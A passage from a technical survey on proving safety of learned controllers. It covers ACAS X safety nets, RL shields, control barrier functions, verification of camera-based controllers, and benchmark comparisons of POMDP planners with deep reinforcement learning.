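The paper presents safety nets for versions of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. The networks alone matched 99.65 per cent of the horizontal table and 97.77 per cent of the vertical one. The paper compares the sizes of the safety nets with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X itself, which gives reductions of almost a thousandfold and about eighteenfold. However, the tables these safety nets replace are much smaller than 4 GiB.

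| System | Original table of scores | Networks | Exceptions | Safety net in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 40.6 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 1.22 GB | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The safety nets guarantee only the best advisory at each grid point, so a plain list of those advisories would be simpler and even smaller. At one byte per advisory, it would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. (A MiB is about 5 per cent more than a MB.) Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the exceptions more efficiently would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. It is still unknown whether the method would save space on the full ACAS X tables, and they warn against using their figures to predict this.

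The networks in these safety nets learned only which advisory is best, not the scores. This makes training easier, but the controller can no longer average scores over a belief. It must round its estimate of the state to the nearest grid point and treat that point as the true state. The guarantee does not cover states between grid points. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu covered whole boxes of continuous states, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of $\tau$.

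Even perfect agreement with the table does not prove safety. If the table contains advice to level off into an intruder's path, as in the counterexample of Jeannin and colleagues, a safety net will reproduce that advice exactly.

### Few inputs and a written specification

All these proofs depend on having only a few inputs. Checking HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, about 40 times as long as checking VerticalCAS, although its networks also had only three inputs. Splitting the range of each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image in two would create about $10^{925}$ cells. Katz, Julian and colleagues write that their method will not scale well to inputs such as images.

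The proofs also need a precise definition of what must not happen. For aircraft, this definition involves two distances, and the controller's inputs include those distances or closely related quantities. For a network that drives from camera images, "do not hit a pedestrian" would have to be defined in terms of pixels, or the proof would need a model of how street scenes produce images. Safety nets also need a table with the correct answer for every input.

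Where both conditions held, researchers could prove useful facts about a neural network controller even though nobody can interpret its individual weights. The analysis of VerticalCAS covered every state within its limits and followed whole encounters, while the check of the real ACAS X table covered only grid points. This does not show that networks are easier to verify than tables, because the real table was much harder to check, with nearly 650 billion points compared with about 36 million for VerticalCAS.

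Less has been proved about planning with beliefs. Jeannin and colleagues assumed exact knowledge of the state, and Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for HorizontalCAS failed when they allowed for sensor errors. A safety guarantee for ACAS X as it flies would have to cover the tracking software, the belief-weighted average and the online costs as well as the table.

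## Proofs about policies learned from experience

The networks in those proofs copied a planner's table, but a network that learns by trial and error has no such table to copy. Schäfers and colleagues write that end-to-end networks offer no guarantees about their behaviour. Training alone provides none, because a high average reward in the situations the network met proves nothing about other situations. Researchers can add a guarantee by analysing the trained network, blocking its dangerous actions while it runs, or training it together with a function that certifies its safety. Each method requires some knowledge of the task in advance.

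### Blocking dangerous actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues used a program called a shield to stop a learner from taking any action that could lead to a specified bad event. In one example, the learner opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. It tries to use as little energy as possible, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

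To build the shield, the designers first model only the part of the task that matters for safety. For the tank, this is the water level, the valve's position and the time since the valve last moved. They assume that up to 1 litre flows out each second and that 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. They need no probabilities and no model of the heater.

An algorithm then treats the task as a game against an opponent who chooses the flows. It marks every state that breaks a rule as lost. It then marks every state from which the opponent can reach a lost state whatever the learner does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. From any remaining state, the learner can always avoid breaking a rule. The calculation resembles the one behind the ACAS X table, but it uses the worst outcome instead of the average. The game for the tank has 602 states.

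While the learner runs, the shield allows an action only if all of the action's possible outcomes in the model are among these safe states. For example, it keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow could fill the tank to 100.

The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can replace the learner's choice when that choice is dangerous. In the second case, the learner may never learn to avoid dangerous actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

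The proof holds for any learning algorithm because it does not depend on how the learner chooses its actions. In one test, a deep Q-network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. It learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of the experiment. In another test, a network played the Atari submarine game Seaquest from screen images while a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The shield got the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers from the game's simulator instead of the images, and a car on a real road has no simulator to supply such data.

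Alshiekh and colleagues write that the main downside of their approach is its need for a model of the danger, which they argue is unavoidable. If the real inflow reached 3 litres per second, the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Shielding when the state is uncertain

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) extended shields to POMDPs. The shield tracks the set of states the system could be in, which are those with nonzero probability in the belief, and updates this set after each action and observation. The update requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities.

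The set is enough because the shield must avoid a bad event with probability one, which means avoiding it from every possible state, however unlikely. The shield therefore allows an action only if the controller will still have a way to stay safe after every possible next observation. Requiring certainty also makes the problem decidable, although solving it may take exponential time, whereas the problem of keeping the risk below a given threshold over an unlimited time is undecidable.

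For rules that only forbid certain states, the designers' model may include transitions that never happen in reality. The shield is then more cautious than necessary, but the proof still holds. If the model omits a transition that does happen, the proof can fail.

Carr and colleagues tested the method on six grid tasks with 37 to 5,976 states. Computing each shield took 2 to 167 seconds. The table shows how often a learning algorithm called REINFORCE broke the safety rules, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation. In two of the settings, the researchers removed the shield after the first 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually.

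| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The policy whose shield was gradually removed learned to behave almost safely without it, but it still broke the rules five times, and no theorem guarantees its safety. A learner given the set of possible states but no shield was not safe either.

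Requiring certainty can also reduce performance. In one task, a rover had to cross a grid without running out of fuel. When episodes were very short, an unshielded learner did better because it risked running out and often arrived in under 13 steps. The shield made the rover turn back to recharge, so the shielded rover did not arrive in time.

The shield would restrict the car even more at the intersection, where the siren detector misses one ambulance in ten. Silence therefore never removes "ambulance coming" from the set of possible states, and the shield would never let the car cross, even though the belief in an ambulance falls to 0.007 after a silent reading. A shield that tolerates small risks would let the car cross, but it needs probabilities, which the simpler shield does not. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned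 model, so any guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

### Barrier functions and learned certificates

These shields need a finite list of states and actions. Control engineers have a related method for systems whose position, speed and steering vary continuously. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as never leaving a chosen set of states. The designer describes the set with a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$, which is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The system stays in the set if the controller always satisfies

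$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, so at speed $v$ it needs $v^2/12$ metres to stop. If the obstacle is $d$ metres away, the spare distance is $h = d - v^2/12$. At 12 metres per second and 30 metres from the obstacle, $h$ is 18 metres. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, the spare distance may shrink by at most 9 metres per second. Coasting would shrink it by 12 metres per second, so the car must brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or harder. At the same speed, it must brake at 4.5 or harder if the obstacle is 18 metres away, and at the full 6 if it is 12 metres away.

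A safety filter applies this condition to the output of any controller, including a trained network. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives a version that replaces the controller's choice with the closest action that satisfies the condition. A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

The filter needs the current state and an accurate model of how the system moves. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 18 metres to stop from the same speed. With the obstacle 18 metres away, a filter that doesn't account for the wet road would calculate 6 metres to spare when the car has none. Sometimes no action satisfies every limit. For example, a rule against braking hard in front of a close-following lorry could conflict with the rule that the car must stop before the obstacle. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in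 *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derived tests that detect such conflicts in advance when the equations of motion are linear.

A formula for $h$ is easy to find for braking but hard for a walking robot. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys methods that train one network to represent $h$ and another to act as the policy. Training penalises both networks at sampled states where the condition fails, and this makes the policy easier to certify. Applications include walking robots, precise drone flight through propeller turbulence, and the control of groups of more than 1,000 agents. The condition has to hold at every state, which a low penalty on the samples does not prove. A verifier still has to check the two networks, and this requires a model of the motion.

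If the check succeeds, the guarantee covers the learned policy itself, and the policy can run without a filter. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) instead used learning in the filter. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, a learned approximation makes the filter faster, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

### Working out what the camera could see

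Dawson and colleagues mostly assume that the controller observes the full state. An image-based controller does not, but a safety rule such as "stay on the runway" refers to the aircraft's true position. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) also defines safety on the true state, and assumes that this state is available during training. To prove that an image-based controller follows such a rule, researchers have to know which images the camera could produce at each position.

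In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to produce those images. They studied a light aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. A camera on the wing takes pictures, another network uses them to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. This controller was not trained by reinforcement learning, but the proof method does not depend on how a network was trained.

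The image generator takes four numbers as input. Two are the aircraft's position across the runway and its heading. The other two are latent variables, which have no fixed meaning and account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images and connected its output to the controller's input. The combined network turns these four numbers into a steering angle, so existing verifiers can analyse it.

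The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. They used these limits to calculate every cell the aircraft could reach next, much as Julian and Kochenderfer did for VerticalCAS. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a narrow region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

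Katz and colleagues had to simplify the problem drastically to make the proof feasible. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original colour images were 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, while the controller used greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Katz and colleagues also replaced their first generator with a simpler network that imitated it. They then narrowed the permitted range of latent values because extreme values had often produced flawed images in early results. This was reasonable, but it means that the proof covers fewer images.

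The guarantee applies only to images that the generator can produce. Its training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. The generator is unlikely to reproduce even its training images exactly, so the researchers measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could generate. This measure helps compare generators, but it does not extend the proof to real images.

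### Larger images and colour

By 2026, verifiers could handle larger images and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies emergency braking in a simulated car. One network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses that estimate and the car's true speed to choose a braking command.

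They divided starting distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Using a generator of greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. The new analysis took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Most of the failures would occur with any controller, because the car's maximum deceleration is 7.93 metres per second squared. Even with full braking throughout, a collision is unavoidable from about 32 per cent of the starting conditions.

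For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a generator whose latent variables represent physical conditions such as lighting. A proof over a range of these variables therefore covers an identifiable range of conditions. In 550 hours they settled more than 80 per cent of the cells, and nearly all of the rest had yet to be analysed.

A more accurate perception network was harder to verify. In about ten hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe for a network whose distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average. For a larger network of a different design, with an average error of 0.17 metres, it proved only 10 cells safe. Engineers may therefore have to choose between a network that performs better and one with stronger safety proofs. The researchers also had only simulated images, and no theorem connects their generators to a real camera.

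*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) avoids generating images by replacing the camera and perception network with tables, one for each environmental condition, that give the probability of each estimate in each state. Each table has the same form as a planner's observation model and can be wrong in the same way. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) warns that a model fitted to data may not account for all perception errors, so a verifier could pass an unsafe system.

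### Testing a sample of starting states

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by verifying a random sample of starting states instead of all of them. The method still requires safety under every image the generator can produce, so the guarantee is probabilistic over starting states and worst-case over camera images.

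The method assumes that the equations of motion are known and that every real image is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some image the generator can produce for the same state. The proof then covers every image within $\varepsilon$ of a generated one, so the generator need not reproduce real images exactly. A verifier follows each of $N$ sampled starting states for $K$ steps and counts the number $V$ for which no unsafe state is reachable. With confidence $1-\delta$,

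$$\Pr[\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}] \ \ge\ \frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states and a $\delta$ of 0.05, which makes the square root about 0.03. If the verifier proved 1,900 of the starts safe, the guaranteed probability would be 92 per cent. Even if it proved all of them safe, the formula would give only 97 per cent, and reaching 99.9 per cent would take about 1.8 million starts. With no failures among the same 2,000 starts, a tighter statistical bound would give about 99.85 per cent. Both bounds apply only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

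The researchers also trained the controllers to be easier to verify. They added a penalty that grows with the spread of the states the verifier considers reachable, trained more often on starting states that were hard to prove safe, and lengthened the horizon in stages. They tested the method on four systems:

- an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator, with 8-by-16-pixel images
- a simulated car following a lane, with images of the same size
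- a physical car at one-tenth scale following a lane in a miniature city, also with 8-by-16-pixel images
- a simulated drone flying near an obstacle, with 64-by-64-pixel images.

All the images were greyscale. The generators for the simulated systems learned from 20,000 images each, and the simulated car's generator was then adapted to the physical car with 400 hand-labelled photographs. The first three controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller, and the drone's learned by reinforcement. On all four systems, the method gave higher guaranteed probabilities than three existing ways of training safe controllers. One of those three ways failed entirely on the drone because it involved trying to verify every possible input image.

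The assumption about the generator is the weakest point. It concerns the worst mismatch under any condition, but Ma and colleagues checked it by averaging the error over a set of test images. That average can be low even if the generator cannot approximate a few images at all, and low sun or a dirty lens could produce such images. The choice of safety rule also matters, because the rules they list for the drone limit its altitude and tilt but do not forbid hitting the obstacle.

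### Does the guarantee belong to the network?

A shield's guarantee does not belong to the learned policy, because it would still hold if someone replaced that policy with any other. In one task from Carr and colleagues, a robot has to cross a maze of traps. A policy that chose actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, random choices could not cause a crash, and the robot reached the exit after about 47 steps. The safety came entirely from the model in the shield, and training could improve only the performance. The same is true of a barrier-function filter.

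The taxiing proof, by contrast, depends on how one particular network responds to images, so engineers would have to repeat it if they retrained the network. Ma and colleagues' bounds and a verified learned certificate are also specific to particular policies, although they too depend on models of the world.

Like a belief-based planner, a shield for an uncertain state tracks the possible states and looks ahead in an explicit model. A network behind such a shield is therefore a hybrid, and its safety record is not evidence that end-to-end learning is safe on its own. But planners do not have this kind of safety built in either. The optimality theorems for DESPOT, for instance, do not rule out crashes, and a designer who wanted to prevent them could add the same shield to the planner.

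Proofs about image-based networks weaken the contrast with planners more directly, because the network runs without a model once the proof is complete. The proof itself needs a model of what the camera could see, which is also what planners lack, but the requirements for that model are less strict. A planner has to estimate how probable an image is in many different states while the vehicle is moving. A worst-case proof needs only the set of possible images, and it can take 1,000 hours because it is done offline.

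The drone of Ma and colleagues is the clearest evidence that end-to-end reinforcement learning can come with guarantees, since its controller learned to fly from images by trial and error. However, each image contains only 4,096 grey values, a tiny fraction of the numbers in a high-definition colour frame.

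## Experiments that run both approaches on the same tasks

Schäfers and colleagues write that planners often find better policies than end-to-end learning. A few experiments have tested this by running both on the same tasks, which gives a comparison of performance that optimality theorems and safety proofs do not. The two approaches rarely start with the same information. The planner usually receives a model of how actions change the state, and its designers often have images labelled with the true state, while the network learns only from images and rewards.

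### Turning a classifier into an observation model

A planner needs the probability of a photograph given the colour of the traffic light. An image classifier $f$ works in the opposite direction and returns the probability of each colour given the photograph. Schäfers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to convert one into the other:

$$O_v(z_v \mid s_v) = \frac{f(s_v \mid z_v)\,\Pr(z_v)}{\Pr(s_v)}$$

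Here $z_v$ is the image and $s_v$ is the visual part of the state, such as the colour of the light. Nobody could calculate $\Pr(z_v)$, the overall probability of that exact photograph, but it is the same for every state and cancels when the belief update rescales its results. The researchers treat all colours as equally likely in advance, so $\Pr(s_v)$ cancels too. The new belief is then

$$b'(s') \propto f(s'_v \mid z_v)\; O_{\neg v}(z_{\neg v} \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

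where $z_{\neg v}$ stands for the other readings, such as the siren detector's.

Suppose the car's previous belief was green with probability 1. In the benchmark's model, a green light stays green with probability 0.6, turns red with probability 0.4, and never turns directly yellow. The classifier then gives a blurred photograph probabilities of 0.5 for yellow, 0.3 for green and 0.2 for red. Multiplying the two sets of numbers gives 0 for yellow, 0.18 for green and 0.08 for red. Dividing by their sum gives a new belief of 0.69 for green and 0.31 for red, which rules out yellow even though the classifier rated it most likely.

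The formula multiplies the evidence from the camera by that from the siren detector. This is valid if the image depends only on the visual part of the state and is independent of the other readings once the state is known. If a photograph of the light also reveals how far away the car is, the update ignores that information. The planner still produces a usable policy, though perhaps not the best one.

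Schäfers and colleagues prove that a classifier with exactly correct probabilities gives the same belief as a full observation model would. The proof assumes equal prior probabilities, and a classifier trained on three times as many green lights as red ones violates that assumption. When a photograph is unclear, the classifier will favour green, and the update will treat that bias as evidence from the photograph. The theorem also does not bound the error in the belief when the classifier is slightly wrong.

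For imperfect classifiers, the researchers added two adjustments. Both use a score $u$ for how unsure the classifier is, which they usually obtained by running it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. The threshold version ignores the image if $u$ exceeds a limit, normally 0.1, by giving every colour the same probability. The weighted version mixes the classifier's answer with equal probabilities:

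$$f_w = u \cdot \frac{1}{|S_v|} + (1-u)\, f \qquad \text{if } u < 0.5$$

It ignores the image if $u$ is 0.5 or more. If the classifier gives green a probability of 0.99 and $u$ is 0.4, the weighted version uses 0.73.

The planner also needs images for the futures it considers. It draws them from a set of labelled photographs and runs the classifier on each, so its plans allow for the classifier's mistakes. Using the labels directly would treat every photograph as unambiguous.

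### Scores on three benchmarks

Schäfers and colleagues built three kinds of task:

- Intersection is the crossing with the siren detector, using photographs of real traffic lights.
- FlowerGrid is a grid of 25 cells in which a photograph of a flower is the only clue to the agent's position, because each cell has its own species. Picking the target flower earns 10, picking a poisonous one costs 10 and ends the run, and reaching the far corner with the target flower earns 100. Moves often go astray.
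- FrozenLake is a grid of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 cells of ice with holes. The agent sees a picture that shows its position, and a sensor reports whether the ice is slippery. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

These tasks have between 32 and 128 states, so only the images make them hard for a planner. The HSVI planner had 300 seconds to compute a policy. The researchers compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN), which received a stack of recent images and learned from 300,000 interactions with the simulator. They tested both methods on previously unseen images and averaged the discounted reward over 1,000 runs.

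| Method | Intersection | FlowerGrid | FrozenLake 4×4 | FrozenLake 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSVI with perception-based beliefs | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| The same, threshold version | −4.47 | 52.3 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| The same, weighted version | −4.11 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| POMCP with perception-based beliefs, threshold version | −15.7 | 30.8 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| DQN from images | −6.35 | 34.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
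| DQN from the classifier's output | −4.03 | 40.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| HSVI using only the current image | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| HSVI told the true visual state | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| HSVI ignoring the images | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

HSVI with perception-based beliefs scored close to the planner that was given the true visual state. It clearly beat the image-based DQN on three of the four tasks and tied with it on the small FrozenLake. Safety is hard to judge from these scores, because the gap of 2.8 on Intersection could mean that the DQN waited about three steps longer per run, or that it crossed on a red light in about one run in 30.

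On the large FrozenLake, the DQN did far worse than a planner that ignored the images. This looks like a failure of training, because a network that almost never reaches the goal by chance gets almost no reward to learn from, and the same algorithm matched the best planner once it had the classifier's output.

The POMCP version did badly even though it had 600 seconds for every decision. On Intersection it scored no better than the planner that ignored the images. Schäfers and colleagues tested it in only ten runs. They blame an inefficient implementation, since its particles followed the correct belief closely. This explanation is plausible, so the low score may reflect the implementation more than the approach. The DQN's results may likewise reflect its mostly default settings more than the approach.

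### Separating labels from planning

The DQN that used the classifier's output had no model of the dynamics, so comparing it with the planner, which used the same classifier, helps show where the planner's advantage came from. This DQN follows partially supervised reinforcement learning (PSRL), Lanier and colleagues' approach, in which a policy learns from predicted features of the state.

On Intersection, the classifier closed 2.32 points of the 2.78-point gap between the image-based DQN and the planner. On the large FrozenLake, it closed the entire gap. Planning therefore added little on these tasks once both methods could use the information in the images. One reason is that the image and the sensor in FrozenLake together reveal almost the whole state, leaving little uncertainty to plan for.

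In FlowerGrid, the classifier raised the DQN's score from 34.5 to 40.1. Replacing the learned policy with HSVI, which still used only the current image, raised it to 45.1. Adding the belief, which combines the current image with past images and the known dynamics, raised it to 56.6. About half of the planner's advantage over the original DQN therefore came from the belief. Schäfers and colleagues mention that a learned policy could also take this belief as input, but they did not test it, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain from the belief requires a planner.

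The comparison does not isolate even the effect of the labels, because the classifiers and the image-based DQN also differed in pretraining and image size. The classifiers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and used images of 128 by 128 or 224 by 224 pixels. The DQN's visual layers were trained from scratch on images of 64 by 64. A fairer test would have used the same pretrained network for those layers.

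Lanier and colleagues tested whether labels help without a planner. They used simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, in which the controller sees short sequences of images. Learning to predict the true state alongside the policy usually made training faster than end-to-end learning. An exception was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. There the end-to-end network did about as well as a learner that saw the true state, and better than a policy that used only the predicted state.

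They also found that training the state estimator first and then freezing it usually worked worse than training it together with the policy. Schäfers and colleagues trained their classifier beforehand, so their comparison may understate how much labels can help a learned policy.

Lanier and colleagues also offer their predictions as evidence of interpretability. On a pendulum task, the mean squared error between the predicted and true states was 1.04, compared with 134 for the internal numbers of an end-to-end network. But end-to-end training does not require a network to store the angle and speed in the same order and units as the researchers do, so a large error does not show that the network lacks the information.

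### Corrupted images

Schäfers and colleagues also replaced some of the images with corrupted ones. In one version, they added black and white specks until the classifier was right only about 40 per cent of the time. In the other, the whole image was noise. The planners with perception-based beliefs lost performance more slowly than the other methods, and still did well on FlowerGrid and FrozenLake at every level of corruption. The image-based DQN was competitive in two of the eight combinations of task and noise, those with specked images on Intersection and on the small FrozenLake.

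The planners did worse on Intersection because the classifier there was often confident and wrong about noisy photographs. Neither adjustment can help with such errors, since both depend on the classifier's estimate of its own uncertainty. This is the most worrying result for safety, because Intersection, the task with the traffic light and the ambulance, was also the one where the classifier's confidence gave no indication of its errors.

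The best adjustment depended on the task. When many images were noisy, ignoring more of them helped on Intersection but hurt on FlowerGrid. A flower classifier with low confidence may still have narrowed 25 species down to a few, and the threshold version discards that information. The weighted version did fairly well on both tasks and had no threshold to tune.

The photographs used for planning contained the same proportion of corrupted images as those in the test, so these experiments do not test how the system handles unexpected failures. The classifier had not trained on corrupted images, but the planner could still learn how often it would receive useless answers. A camera that failed in a way not represented in the planning photographs would be a harder test.

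### Changes made after training

Deglurkar and colleagues did change the conditions after training. Their method, Visual Tree Search, uses the two trained networks mentioned earlier, one to score particles against an image and one to generate images for the search. A third network proposes likely states from the current image, and these replace some of the particles. The researchers supplied the model of the robot's motion and trained the networks on images from states sampled throughout the environment.

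They compared it with three other methods, of which only DVRL is end-to-end reinforcement learning. DVRL learns an internal belief. The other two methods also plan. DualSMC combines a learned particle filter with a planner that does not consider future observations, and PlaNet learns a compact model from images and plans with it.

In Floor Positioning, a robot has to use four distance readings to work out which of two similar floors it is on. In 3D Light-Dark, it moves through a realistic hallway using 32 by 32 pixel colour camera images, which are noisy in the dark part of the hallway. After training, the researchers added two penalty zones ("traps") to the hallway. In a separate test, they replaced the usual noise with black squares that hid part of each image. *Visual Learning-based Planning for Continuous High-Dimensional POMDPs* (Deglurkar, Lim and colleagues, 2021), a longer version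 of the same paper, lists the results.

| Success rate (%) | Visual Tree Search | DualSMC | DVRL | PlaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor Positioning | 97.6 | 94.0 | 91.0 | not reported |
| 3D Light-Dark | 99.6 | 99.0 | 76.1 | 72.7 |
| 3D Light-Dark with new traps | 97.7 | 99.2 | 76.6 | 67.6 |
| 3D Light-Dark with black squares | 97.0 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 36.8 |

The DualSMC figures for Light-Dark exclude the four of its ten training runs in which it never learned to reach the goal. Visual Tree Search trained for 9.4 hours on Light-Dark, against 81 hours for DVRL and 157 for PlaNet. It was much slower in use than the other methods, taking about 0.26 seconds per decision on Floor Positioning and 0.80 on Light-Dark. The others took less than 0.05 seconds according to the published paper, although the longer version lists times of up to 0.06.

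The traps barely changed the success rates, because a robot could cross one and still reach the goal. Average rewards in successful runs differed greatly: 85 for Visual Tree Search, 35 for PlaNet, about 0 for DualSMC and −136 for DVRL. But the traps were invisible in the images and appeared only in the reward function, which the planner used during its search, so the trained policies had no way to detect them. The test shows that engineers can give a planner a new instruction without retraining it, which is a real advantage. It does not show that a planner is better at detecting new dangers.

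The black squares changed the camera images, so they are a fairer test of robustness. Visual Tree Search's success rate fell by 2.6 percentage points and DVRL's by 3.2. DVRL also lost more reward in its successful runs, about 15 points against 8 for Visual Tree Search. DVRL, the end-to-end policy, was still much more robust to the change than PlaNet and DualSMC, which both plan, so an explicit planning step did not by itself make a controller robust.

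Hoerger and colleagues later compared Visual Tree Search with stronger baselines on Floor Positioning, and the ranking reversed. The baselines included a recurrent network from Ni and colleagues and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains a policy on experience simulated with it. Both reached the goal in all 100 trials, while Visual Tree Search reached it in 88. The recurrent network also had the highest average reward, 64.4, compared with 60.3 for VOiLA, Hoerger and colleagues' own planner, and 23.5 for Visual Tree Search. Each method trained for less than half an hour, whereas Visual Tree Search had trained for almost six hours in the original study, so the shorter training may partly explain the reversal.

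In their main experiment, they also ran learned policies on the four-legged robot's task, using the same two wall arrangements for training and the same three new ones for testing. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs in which the robot reached its goal.

| Wall arrangement | VOiLA, 50,000 training steps | DreamerV3, 600,000 | Recurrent network, 600,000 | Recurrent network, 2.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
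| 1 (seen in training) | 94 | 86 | 94 | 96 |
| 3 (new) | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (new) | 84 | 46 | 70 | 46 |
| 5 (new) | 88 | 40 | 48 | 38 |

In the second training arrangement, all of these methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The recurrent network was therefore as good as the planner in familiar conditions, and it was much faster. Neither learned method ever reached the goal in arrangement 3, which required the robot to go south after both training arrangements had required it to go north.

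More training made the recurrent network better in the first arrangement and worse in the fourth and fifth. Hoerger and colleagues found that the longer-trained policy cut the corner more closely, which saved time where the passage was wide but caused collisions where it was narrower. An engineer who compared only scores in the training arrangements would have chosen the policy that failed more often elsewhere.

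The planner had important information that the learned policies lacked. Its state included the wall positions, and its initial belief covered all five possible arrangements, including the three unfamiliar ones. It still had to identify the right arrangement from images, and its trained observation model did this for wall positions it had never seen. Nothing in the learned policies' training indicated that there might be a southern route. The obvious remedy would be to train them on many random arrangements, which the study did not try.

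In a separate test, VOiLA learned its models entirely in simulation and then guided a physical robot to a hidden target in all ten runs. The robot used 36 distance readings from a laser scanner instead of a camera. No learned policy ran on the robot for comparison.

### Pedestrians in a driving simulator

*Hybrid Online POMDP Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safer Self-Driving Cars* (Pusse and Klusch, 2019) compared both approaches on simulated accidents with pedestrians. Pusse and Klusch took nine scenarios from a study of real accidents in Germany and varied the pedestrian's speed and distance to produce about 38,000 scenes. The planner was a version of DESPOT that samples dangerous outcomes more often than they occur. The reinforcement learner was a deep network trained over a million simulated runs. They also tested a hybrid, HyLEAP, which used the planner to choose actions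 and a trained network to estimate the value of the beliefs in the planner's search tree.

The simulator gave all of these controllers the exact position of every visible pedestrian, rather than camera images. The network received a drawn map showing the car's surroundings and planned path. A separate path planner steered, so the controllers chose only whether to speed up, slow down or hold their speed.

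| Controller | Scenarios in which it was safest | Crashes (%) | Near-misses (%) | Average impact speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyLEAP (hybrid) | 5 | 3.01 | 8.19 | 14.27 |
| POMDP planner | 3 | 2.95 | 6.22 | 16.44 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 1 | 3.88 | 8.27 | 19.18 |
| Simple reactive rule | 0 | 3.29 | 6.86 | 5.35 |

The hybrid was the safest controller in five of the nine scenarios, but on average the planner crashed slightly less often, by about 6 runs in 10,000, and had clearly fewer near-misses. The simple reactive rule crashed less often than the deep network and hit pedestrians at a much lower speed than any other controller, although it took longer to reach the goal. Without this rule for comparison, the more complex methods would have looked better than they were.

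The planner and the network failed in different ways. The network had trained with pedestrians who walked at 0.6 to 2 metres per second, but the tests included slower and faster ones. When a slow pedestrian was far ahead, it often stopped correctly and then accelerated too early. The planner sometimes held its speed in front of slow pedestrians because none of its sampled futures contained a crash. It also assumed that people walk straight towards a goal. When a pedestrian zigzagged along the pavement, its belief could not keep up with the changes in direction and the car trailed behind, while the network overtook safely. Both methods had trouble where the tests departed from what their designers had given them, which was a set of training scenes for the network and a model of walking for the planner.

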